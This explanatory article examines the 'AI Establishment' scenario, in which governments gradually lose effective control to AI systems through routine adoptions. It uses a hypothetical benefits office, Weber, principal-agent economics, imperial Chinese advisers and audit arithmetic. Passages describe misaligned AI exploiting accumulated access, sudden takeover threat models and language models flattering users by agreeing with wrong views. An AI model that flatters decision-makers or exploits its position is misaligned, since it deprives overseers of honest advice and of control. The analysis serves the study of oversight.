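# Could AI take over governance gradually? The "AI Establishment" scenario

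## What does the "AI Establishment" scenario claim?

The "AI Establishment" scenario is a hypothesis about how artificial intelligence could come to govern a country without a coup, a machine revolt or a change in any law. Governments and companies adopt AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as clearing a backlog or catching fraud, and each adoption makes sense to the people who approve it. According to the hypothesis, after enough adoptions, ministers and executives would still sign decisions but could no longer judge them, change them or take the work back from the AI systems. Those systems would then hold the practical power that permanent officials and senior managers hold now.

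Advising a government brings considerable power. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a magazine investigation of AI in the British government, quotes a former senior civil servant who recalled that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials" because the civil service had a "monopoly on advice". No law gave officials this position, and in the scenario software takes it over.

Put in a form that could turn out false, the claim has four parts:

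1. People keep the legal right to decide.
2. The practical ability to decide passes to AI systems.
3. This happens across many institutions that rely on one another, and not just in one careless agency.
4. It happens through adoptions that looked reasonable at the time.

Any of these claims could be wrong. Parliaments might hand legal powers to software outright, or officials might keep overruling it whenever they see fit. The damage might stay inside a few badly run agencies, or somebody might have planned the whole thing.

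### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to understand a decision, choose differently and enforce that choice. A minister who signs forty documents in an evening has formal authority over all of them but may have effective control over only a few.

Economists have studied this split for decades. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked when a boss who has the right to decide loses control of the decision, and argued that it depends on how well informed she is. She can always overrule her subordinate. But if she has had no time to study the matter and they want roughly the same things, it is rational for her to approve his proposal rather than risk picking something worse.

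The AI Establishment scenario goes further than Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the boss could still learn the facts if she made the effort and could still veto the decision. In the scenario, she can no longer do either, because nobody still in the organization knows how to check the decision or because reversing it would stop the work.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that to hold delegated work to account, people need enough information, competence, resources and authority to challenge decisions and to revise or end the arrangement. A law can give an official the authority, but not the competence to read a statistical model or the time to do it. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares AI in administration with the ministers of imperial China, using the term "verification gap" for the difference between what a decision-maker must approve and what she can check.

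### Five degrees of delegation

Handing over a decision is rarely all or nothing. It helps to separate five degrees, and an email inbox has an example of each:

1. AI informs. The mail program warns you that a message comes from an address you have never dealt with.
2. AI drafts. It writes a reply, which you edit and send.
3. AI recommends. It proposes that you accept Tuesday's meeting and decline Thursday's.
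4. AI decides subject to human veto. It accepts Tuesday's meeting in ten minutes unless you press cancel.
5. AI decides alone. The spam filter deletes a message and you never learn that it came.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this back to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A similar recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), sorts AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The last two roughly match the fourth and fifth degrees above. The paper also argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. If that is right, a better model does not move an office up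 the scale unless somebody decides to give it more autonomy.

An office's place on the scale doesn't settle who has control, though. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final sign-off. That arrangement is only the third degree on the scale. An official at that degree who approves two hundred recommendations in a morning may well have less control than a colleague at the fourth degree who has time to examine the few cases that matter.

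### Why "Establishment"

The word "Establishment" comes from British political journalism. Henry Fairlie made it famous in a Spectator column of 23 September 1955, later reprinted as *How The Spectator invented the Establishment* (2007), though he had "rediscovered" an existing term, according to The Spectator's *The Establishment Game* (1959). Fairlie used it to mean "the whole matrix of official and social relations within which power is exercised", which extended beyond the official centres of power. His examples ranged from the Prime Minister and the Archbishop of Canterbury to the chairman of the Arts Council and the editor of the Times Literary Supplement. His evidence was the affair of Burgess and Maclean, two British diplomats who had disappeared. People of the missing men's own class, he wrote, had put subtle but powerful pressure on those whose job was to take an interest in the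 case. The most active of them, Lady Violet Bonham Carter, no longer had any formal political power.

Fairlie's Establishment had no charter and no single headquarters, and voters could not dismiss it. Young (1962) quoted Hugh Thomas's phrase for such people and institutions, "effectively beyond democratic control". As in Fairlie's Establishment, power in an AI Establishment would lie in connections, and no single system would govern anyone. For example, one agency's system might estimate a person's income, a second agency's system might use the estimate to choose whom to investigate, and a court's software might summarise the file when the person appeals.

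The comparison is imperfect because Fairlie's people dined together and knew what they were protecting, whereas AI systems in separate agencies may have no common aim. They may share an origin, since Dunn points out that British institutions rely on underlying models from the United States and China, but that does not mean they share an interest. Even in Britain, "Establishment" never had a settled meaning, which is a reason to define the AI version by a test that an office can pass or fail.

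### One benefits office over ten years

In a hypothetical benefits office, sixty caseworkers decide 600 disability claims a day. Each caseworker handles ten, spending about 45 minutes on each claim. By law, the director decides every claim through staff who act in her name.

In year one, the office buys a system that gathers each claimant's records and flags anything missing. Claims that used to wait three weeks for a missing document now wait two days. Staff lose very little, though they no longer ring doctors and employers and so don't hear the things people mention on the phone.

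In year three the system starts drafting the decision letters. The letters get clearer and the backlog disappears. But new caseworkers used to discover flaws in their reasoning by writing it out, so those who join after year three can't work out a decision from scratch.

In year five the system recommends an award or a refusal. Two caseworkers with the same file used to disagree one time in six and now almost never do, and an outside audit finds fewer errors than before. Caseworkers can accept the recommendation with one click but must write a page of explanation to reject it. They no longer form their own view of a case first, and nobody can say what the system left out of the summary. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, considered this near-accuracy dangerous because people stop being suspicious of a tool that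 is almost always right.

In year seven, decisions go out after 48 hours unless a caseworker stops them, and claimants have their money within the week. The director lets the staff shrink to six, mostly through retirement. Each caseworker is responsible for 100 decisions a day. Without breaks, that leaves four and a half minutes for each decision, which is enough time to stop one that looks odd but not to read the file.

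By year ten the system decides alone and people see only the appeals. It makes each decision in minutes, at any hour, for a small fraction of the old cost. The appeals staff work from the system's own summaries, and no one has updated the casework manual since year six. To go back, the office would have to find about fifty people, train them with hardly anyone left to teach them, and find a way to pay claimants in the meantime.

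The director still has the legal power to decide. Suppose a new minister orders more generous treatment for claimants who also care for a relative. The supplier adjusts the system and the totals change, but nobody in the office can work out whether they changed because of the carers or whether some other group of claimants lost out. The minister had the authority to give the order, but she doesn't know whether it took effect.

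A reader's comment under the forum essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* explains why staff might not notice any of this. People hand over the most demanding decisions first, and those are the ones that built their judgment. Their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. There is some evidence that skills fade in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. This is one study of one skill, and the decline it found is far smaller than an office losing the ability to do its work.

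The story is slanted toward its outcome, because the director had other options. She could have kept ten caseworkers deciding a random share of claims by hand. In year seven, she could have used the gain to give each file more time instead of spending less on salaries. An office that chose differently might have had both quick payments and effective control. Even in this story, the claimants may be better off in year ten than they were in year one. The scenario can happen without the service getting worse, but only if most directors choose as this one did, in enough offices that depend on each other.

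### Drift, misaligned AI, and people who rule through AI

Quite different accounts can end in that same office, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, control could drift to AI without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing systems because they trust the results and no one requires them to check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds competitive pressure as a cause. Drift also includes gradual disempowerment, the broader idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. Researchers have given drift less attention than AI that actively undermines control,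 and the 2026 edition of the safety report covers it mainly in a footnote and in the chapter on human autonomy.

A misaligned AI, one that does not pursue what the people it serves intend, could also exploit the position that drift has given it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or a malfunction. On this account, the benefits office might run well for years and then go wrong quickly. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach such a state unless it strategically manages the pressures to deploy AI. Their case is theoretical, and they do not quantify the risk.

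In the remaining version, people still hold power, but far fewer of them do. This overlaps with the threat in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), where a small group replaces the staff it would otherwise have to persuade, but it doesn't require a coup. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an essay on the Trump administration's cuts to the US civil service, argues that the number and continuity of officials protect against sudden change, and that a president could alter the government's behaviour at once if AI replaced them. Dunn worries about the companies that make the models.

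This last version contradicts part of the claim, because the officials have lost control to whoever sets the system's instructions. Writers disagree about how to describe the present. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain advanced AI systems already work as "de facto centers of power" and are no longer only instruments of existing institutions. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that people are already governed with AI but will not be fully governed by it any time soon. The benefits office example suggests settling each case by finding out who can both change what the system does and confirm that it changed. If a minister or a supplier can do both, people hold the power.

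This scenario differs from the sudden takeover that people usually imagine when they hear "AI takes over". *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes the sudden kind in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. Unlike such a takeover, the AI Establishment has no date and may not have to overcome any resistance, since each step is an improvement that somebody asked for. It also doesn't require superhuman AI, only systems good enough that checking them seems a waste of money. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* links the gradual scenario to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote of humanity "going out with a whimper". The line between gradual and sudden can still blur. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes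 an accumulative loss of control in which weaknesses build up until a trigger point, and misaligned AI exploiting its position would look much like that.

### What would count as evidence

A scenario this gradual is easy to see everywhere, so it matters which observations could count against it. Wide use of AI is weak evidence for the scenario, because an office can use AI for everything and still be in charge.

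The rate at which staff overrule the system is more useful, but it is ambiguous on its own, because staff should seldom overrule a system that is nearly always right. An independent check makes the rate easier to interpret. For example, auditors could plant errors among the recommendations, or have experienced people decide a sample of cases without seeing what the system proposed. If reviewers approve the planted errors, they have lost effective control, even if they are formally in charge. Catching the errors shows that they can at least still understand the decisions.

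Niu suggests some symptoms that institutions could record: the chain of evidence behind a decision gets harder to audit, decision-makers see fewer options when choosing, and the routes for objecting get weaker. The scenario gains support if these symptoms worsen as an agency moves from the first degree of delegation to the fourth, and loses support if they hold steady or improve because software keeps better records than people did.

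Public scandals are a poor gauge of how often AI fails, so a decade with few of them would prove very little. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu interprets this as a sign that able bureaucracies absorb failures internally, where voters never see them. But able bureaucracies may also fail less often, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

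The strongest evidence would come from governments trying to stop using an AI system. If they regularly switch off systems that serve badly, and carry on with people or a different supplier at tolerable expense and disruption, then people in those institutions have kept effective control. If they know a system serves badly but keep it because nothing else can do the work, they are locked in, as the scenario predicts. One agency in this position would be an ordinary scandal, but the scenario requires many, each unable to give up its system partly because the others haven't given up theirs.

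## How can an adviser gain power without any legal authority?

Rulers depended on advisers they could not check long before computers existed. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society* (1922). He wrote that the political "master" always faces the trained official as a "dilettante facing the expert", because the official knows the files and the rules and the master doesn't. Weber thought this held whether the master was an absolute king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums.

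Frederick the Great of Prussia issued furious decrees abolishing serfdom, but according to Weber his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur, even though they had no legal veto. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because everything he knew came from his own bureaucracy, while a constitutional king could learn from public criticism of it. Officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret, especially from parliaments.

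Judges can also lack technical expertise. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislatures and the public to oversee.

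Rulers tried to limit their experts' power by gathering them into councils, making them argue in front of one another, and using each to keep the others in check. Weber said it was impossible to say in general how well this worked, and he thought such councils tended to disappear once governments needed quick decisions. The method also relies on experts who disagree, and three AI systems built on the same underlying model may all give a minister the same mistaken advice.

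Weber also cautioned that being indispensable does not by itself make anyone powerful, since slave economies could not function without slaves, who had no power. By the same reasoning, an office that would stop working without its software hasn't lost effective control for that reason alone.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists and political scientists call Weber's difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal is someone who wants a task done, and an agent is whoever does it for her. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, give the examples of a manager and an employee, a president and an agency, and Congress and the bureaucracy. In each case, watching the agent perfectly would be impossible or too expensive for the principal. If the agent's aims differ from hers, he can serve his own without her noticing. A homeowner has this problem with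 a plumber when she can't tell whether the boiler needs replacing.

Aghion and Tirole, who build openly on Weber, put the problem into a formula. Let *E* be the chance that the boss learns enough to choose for herself, and *e* the chance that her subordinate does. Let *B* be the value to her of the best option. Finally, let *α*, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of that value she gets on average when he picks his own favourite. Before counting the cost of her own study, she can expect

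*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

The first part comes from decisions she makes herself and the second from his proposals that she approves. Suppose a minister has time to study one decision in twenty, her officials are well informed 95% of the time, and *α* is 0.9. The officials then effectively make 90% of the decisions, and she still gets about 86% of the value she could have had. Few ministers would work longer hours to get the rest. But if *α* falls to 0.5, she gets only about 50%, even though the same number of well-prepared proposals arrive for her signature. Aghion and Tirole assume that the boss knows how far her subordinate's aims match hers, but a minister with a new AI system may have to guess.

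In Aghion and Tirole's model, some loss of control is worth accepting. Subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good ideas, so a boss who interferes less may get better ones. They also find that, in one sense, the best-run organizations always overload their bosses. Urgent deadlines and having several superiors also shift real authority to subordinates.

Scholars dispute whether an AI system can be an "agent" in this sense. The subordinate in the model wants things for himself, such as promotion or an easier job, and software has no career. Farrell and Shalizi, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), call it a category error to think of large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They see these systems as a "social technology", like markets or bureaucracies, that reorganizes relations among people. For example, leaders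 in Beijing might ask a language model to assess provincial officials, but those officials can order their staff to write flattering documents for it to read. Farrell and Shalizi think nobody yet knows whether senior officials or their subordinates will benefit more.

That is a good objection to treating software as a scheming courtier, but the principal can still lose control whenever the advice she gets serves something other than her aims and she can't tell. The cause might be an ambitious official, a badly chosen training target or a provincial governor who has learned what kind of reports sway the model's advice.

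### From the front desk to the computer system

In some government agencies, software took over officials' judgment decades before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch public services. It starts with the "street-level bureaucrat", an official who deals with citizens directly and has real freedom to decide what each one gets.

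The officials who awarded student grants once had much of this freedom. They estimated what a shopkeeper with poor accounts could contribute, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

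The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, so officials had less and less freedom. By the early 1980s they could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law replaced them with clerks who typed in forms while the computer decided. A person examined the application only if the student objected. After a reorganization around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too.

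Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later consider the circumstances. A new law and computer system then replaced this discretion in most cases with fixed fines based on a photograph and a number plate. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing no longer had a chance of a lower fine.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that this freedom of judgment moved to the people who designed the systems. The designers had to decide, for example, how to define a vague term in the law or which agencies' databases to connect, and each choice now applied to everyone at once. Politicians approved the budgets and the rule changes but never explicitly debated whether they wanted the transformation. Some control remained, since an administrative court rejected how the designers had coded the rules on students'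 travel expenses.

Citizens also benefited. A computer isn't influenced by seeing who came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. They limit their claim to large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

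Language models weaken that limit because they can handle work that nobody has reduced to if-then rules. They are also harder for their designers to explain. Someone wrote each rule in the Dutch systems, so someone could read it, explain it or defend it in court, but nobody writes a language model's rules line by line, and Farrell and Shalizi note that much of how these models work internally is still obscure. A designer may have the power to change the model without being able to say how it will treat a particular applicant.

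### Three Chinese courts

Niu argues from three episodes in imperial Chinese history that an adviser can also gain power without making any decisions. Each episode illustrates a different source of this power: the risk of dissenting, control of what reaches the ruler, and control of drafts.

The first comes from the last years of the Qin dynasty, in the third century BC. The chancellor Zhao Gao was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would obey him. He brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some said nothing, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted. The historian Sima Qian wrote that all the officials were terrified of him after that. The emperor could see that the animal was a deer, but he could no longer count on hearing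 the truth about things he couldn't see for himself.

Under the Tang dynasty, power moved to the people who carried the documents. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular civil service could, so they turned to palace eunuchs. These Commissioners for Privy Affairs began as messengers and gradually acquired the right to put some reports ahead of others. They could influence decisions without forging anything, because news of a famine can't affect the emperor's decision to approve a military campaign if it reaches him afterward. A later official history recorded that the commissioners' power eventually exceeded the chancellor's.

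The Ming case is the most telling because the ruler had tried to prevent this. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. But one man could not answer every document from the provinces, and a group of secretaries soon began attaching slips of paper with suggested replies. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in vermilion ink. He could do so with a stroke of the brush, while rejecting one meant thinking the case through and writing a new answer. The official history of the dynasty says that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". The work that had made the prime minister powerful still had to be done, and the secretaries took it over.

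Niu chose these cases because they separate the three levers clearly. They illustrate well how an adviser can gain power, but they do not show how often this happens, because Niu does not compare them with a sample of courts where the ruler kept control.

### Language models that flatter, retrieve and draft

Niu matches each lever to a feature of present-day AI systems. The cost of dissent corresponds to flattery, which can arise from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. People choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that are confident or that agree with them, the language model learns to give such answers whether or not they are true. Niu cites experiments from 2023 in which language models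 agreed with users' stated views even when those views were wrong. A minister who asks whether her favourite policy will work could get encouragement that looks like analysis.

The parallel with the Qin court is loose. Zhao Gao's officials lied because they feared the chancellor, and they contradicted their ruler to his face, but a flattering language model confirms what the ruler already believes. In both cases, though, the truthful answer carries a penalty that the ruler doesn't see.

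The Tang messengers are a closer match for retrieval, the step in which an AI system looks up documents before it answers. Many systems convert each document and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the question's, and passes only the top few to the language model. A lawyer may never learn of a court ruling that went against the usual view if its wording ranks it fifteenth, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Unlike a eunuch, software can keep a record of everything it left out, and Niu proposes making such records compulsory.

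Drafts influence officials much as they influenced Ming emperors. Niu's example is the American case of *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Most people blamed the lawyer, but Niu also blames the situation, because looking up every citation took far more effort than accepting a fluent, properly formatted draft. However, the example also shows that somebody in that legal system was still checking, since the false precedents came to light and the lawyer was penalized. An office where nobody argues the other side has less protection against such errors.

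In the Chinese examples, each lever belonged to a different group in a different century. Today an official can ask a single AI assistant to find the files, summarize them and write the reply. If separate people did those jobs, one of them might notice that the reply didn't fit the files. When one assistant does all three, an omission at the first step carries through to the reply, which will still agree with the summary.

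### Ten countries, 2016 to 2024

Niu's comparison of ten advanced industrial democracies linked more digital administrations to fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu measured failures with the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports and other public sources. For digital administration, Niu used the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the extent and sophistication of a government's online services from 0 to 1. Niu compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a general trend, and used the previous year's index to predict each year's incidents.

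| What the model predicts | Estimate for the index | Standard error | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any incident was recorded (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Whether any incident was recorded (logit model) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (logarithm) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

In the linear model, a 0.1 rise in the index goes with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that a country has any recorded incident the next year. The number of incidents per person barely changes. Niu reads this as a sign that digital administration affects whether failures become public at all, but doesn't reduce their scale once they do. A separate model links a country's education and skills to later growth in its AI workforce (0.492, with a standard error of 0.261). Niu takes this to suggest that capable states can build up AI while hearing less about its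 failures.

These results are weak. The linear estimate is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. The logit estimate is significant at the 5% level but rests on six countries, because the method drops any country where incidents appeared every year or never. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 country-years contain less information than they would with yearly data. Niu describes the third model as covering cases where an incident had already become public, yet it uses the same 80 country-years as the first. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and does not claim to have measured how safe any system is.

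Even a much stronger result could not show whether failures were hidden or prevented. Niu leans toward hidden failures, citing the Robodebt scheme in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, two highly digitized states where harm built up for a long time with little public attention. But two known scandals can't show how many administrations attract little attention because they work well. Finding out would require reopening a sample of ordinary decisions and counting the mistakes, and whether anyone does so depends partly on the cost.

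### When checking stops paying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of checking AI's work to become the main limit on what people can safely hand to it. In their theoretical model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. As the gap between the two costs widens, it becomes rational for firms to use systems that nobody has checked, particularly when other people bear part of the risk. Fewer people also learn to check the work, because firms automate the junior jobs that used to teach it.

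The same thing can happen in one office without anyone being careless. Checking a case pays only if

error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching the error > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong decision costs £500 and checking it costs £8. These figures are invented, but experiments on human review can measure how likely a check is to catch an error.

| Situation | Error rate | Chance of catching an error | Benefit of a check | Cost of a check |
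|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is new | 2% | 50% | £5 | £8 |
| Errors have risen | 10% | 50% | £25 | £8 |
| Errors have risen and skill has faded | 10% | 10% | £5 | £8 |

At first, each check costs the office £8 and saves £5, so a sensible manager stops the checks. Some years later the error rate rises to 10%, perhaps because the supplier has updated the model or the claimants' circumstances have changed. A check would now save £25, but nobody knows this because the office stopped counting errors when it stopped checking. By the time someone asks, the reviewers are out of practice and catch only one error in ten. A check would then save only £5, so a manager who redoes the sum will again decide not to check. The error rate would now have to exceed 16% for checking to save more than it costs, up from 3.2% when the reviewers were skilled.

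A small audit could prevent this. If the office decides a million cases a year, checking a random 1% of them takes 10,000 checks and costs £80,000, compared with £8 million for checking them all. In a normal year the sample contains about 200 errors, and the reviewers find about 100 of them. If the error rate rises to 10%, they find about 500, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance.

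In a normal year, the audit costs £30,000 more than it saves, since the 100 errors it catches are worth only £50,000. It is still worth buying because it warns when errors rise. If errors reached 10% while reviewers were still skilled, checking every case for a year would cost £8 million and save £25 million. That £17 million gain would justify the audit even if errors rose like this only once in five hundred years.

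The audit has to begin while the reviewers are still good at their job. If they later catch only one error in ten, they would find about 100 in a sample with 1,000 errors, the same number as when they caught half of 200. The office would see a steady result even though five times as many people were receiving wrong decisions. Planting known errors in the sample would reveal the reviewers' loss of skill.

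These sums also hold only if the office pays for its mistakes. If most of the £500 falls on the claimant, and the office loses only £50 in handling complaints, then a check is worth £2.50 to the office even when the error rate is 10% and the reviewers are skilled. The office would have no financial reason to check, although the public would benefit from the checks.

AI might narrow the gap by making checks cheaper. Caputo argues that courts, legislatures and the public could use it to search huge records, translate technical material and identify the assumptions behind an agency's decision, letting them examine the substance where they now often review only the procedure. In the example, cutting the cost of a check from £8 to £2 would make checking worthwhile even at the original 2% error rate, if the checker still caught half the errors. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it would, because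 AI systems can share blind spots, so using one to verify another can give false confidence. If the checker caught only one error in ten, each £2 check would save £1 on average.

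## Why might many reasonable decisions add up to a loss of human control?

An office that stops checking its software can still recover if it can hire people who know the work, or if a minister notices the errors and steps in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this outside help could disappear because other offices, companies and governments would be going through the same change. People and institutions would only have to keep following their ordinary incentives for this to happen.

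The argument has six claims, and they differ in how well anyone can check them today.

| Claim | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | Observed, though people disagree about how well they do it |
| They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thinking | Votes and purchases are observable, but the effect of dependence is an inference from history |
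| If they depend on people less, people will have less influence over them | Forecast |
| Where they already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do | Forecast |
| A loss of influence in one of them makes losses in the others worse | Observed in particular cases, forecast as a general trend |
| Together, these losses could leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes | Forecast |

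The conclusion depends most on the claim that people lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. If that claim is wrong, voters could live off what AI produces and still govern themselves. The conclusion also depends on the loss of influence spreading from one area to others, because otherwise a government that still answered to its voters could repair the economy.

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged the premise by asking when humans were ever in control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cowen and replies that no single body was in charge, but people's preferences still shaped events because every powerful institution needed people to cooperate.

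The economic figures in *Gradual Disempowerment* show that the economy depends on people, but they also give a reason to doubt that AI will change this. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% for over a century. That share survived electrification and computers, so it might survive AI too. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how far AI will advance.

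### What the state needs from its citizens

States have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need made governments more responsive. A government that wanted educated workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while someone overthrows him.

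AI could weaken the ties between a government and its citizens. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and the government would have less financial reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. With automated surveillance and weapons, the government could stop a protest early without asking any soldier to fire on a crowd. And if AI drafted and interpreted the laws, they might grow so complex that citizens couldn't use them without AI's help.

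Governments would have ordinary reasons to hand more of their work to AI. Rival states may be doing the same, software is cheaper than staff, and a minister doesn't have to worry that it will take bribes or build its own following.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss of human control. In relative disempowerment, life may improve while people's say in it shrinks. Crime and petty corruption fall, and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards still meet, but they may need other AI systems to understand what they are overseeing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep basic freedoms, or even to afford food and energy. Officials or automated procedures treat human input as a source of error or a security risk, and the state works to preserve itself.

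The AI Establishment scenario requires only relative disempowerment, so it could happen even if the more frightening parts of the disempowerment argument are wrong.

### The comparison with oil states

Nobody has seen a state that doesn't need its people, so Kulveit and colleagues use the closest example, "rentier states", which get most of their income from outside sources such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can ignore them more easily. Citizens who pay little tax get less involved in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. Profits from AI might have the same effect.

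The comparison is suggestive but has weaknesses. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it has stayed one. It also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so we can't tell from its example whether the taxes or the older institutions kept it democratic. Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work and often pay less tax than they did while working, yet politicians court them because they vote.

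Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion of *Gradual Disempowerment* but doubts that taxes matter much to it. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives some historical support for this view, citing van Noort's argument that a larger share of factory employment makes mass mobilization both more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthens ordinary people against elites.

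If citizens have leverage over their government because it needs their work, AI poses a greater danger than oil wealth does, because even the richest oil state still needs clerks, engineers and soldiers, and a heavily automated state might not. On the other hand, many of the countries adopting AI already have courts, parties and a free press, which many oil states lacked when they began earning oil money.

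AI could also shift power away from the state. Bullock and colleagues describe free societies as a balance between a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to restrain it. If private groups gain more from AI than governments do, the state may become too weak to enforce its laws. That would be a serious problem, but a different one from an AI Establishment.

### Two agencies that would both rather wait

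Suppose a tax agency and a benefits agency use each other's records and hire from the same pool of experienced caseworkers. When people decide the cases, each agency's work is worth 10 points a year. An agency that hands its decisions to AI saves 3 points but loses 2 because its staff get worse at catching mistakes. The other agency also loses 2 points, because it receives wrong records and has fewer experienced people to hire. The table lists the tax agency's result first.

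| | Benefits agency keeps people deciding | Benefits agency hands decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agency keeps people deciding | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| Tax agency hands decisions to AI | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

The tax agency gains a point by adopting AI whatever the benefits agency does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the benefits agency doesn't adopt, and 9 instead of 8 if it does. The benefits agency faces the same choice. Neither director makes a mistake by adopting, but when both adopt, each agency gets 9 instead of the 10 it would have had if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

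The trap arises only if AI saves each agency between 2 and 4 points. If it saved only 1 point, neither agency would adopt it, and if it saved 5, both would adopt it and be better off, with 11 points each. The range widens as more agencies depend on each other. With ten agencies that harm one another in this way, each would still adopt AI for any saving above 2 points, but they would all end up worse off unless it saved more than 20.

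Two agencies in one government also answer to a shared authority. A finance minister could charge each agency that adopts AI 2 points for the harm it does to the other, and both would then do better to keep human decision-makers. Rival countries have no such authority above them, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would need international coordination.

The competitive pressure on a country that holds back on AI depends on how much growth it gives up. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 4%, the slower one will still be 91% as large as its rival after ten years. Many voters might accept that to stay in charge. If the growth rates were 5% and 20%, the slower economy would be only 26% as large. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate this gap, although the claim that competitors will displace anyone who resists depends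 on it.

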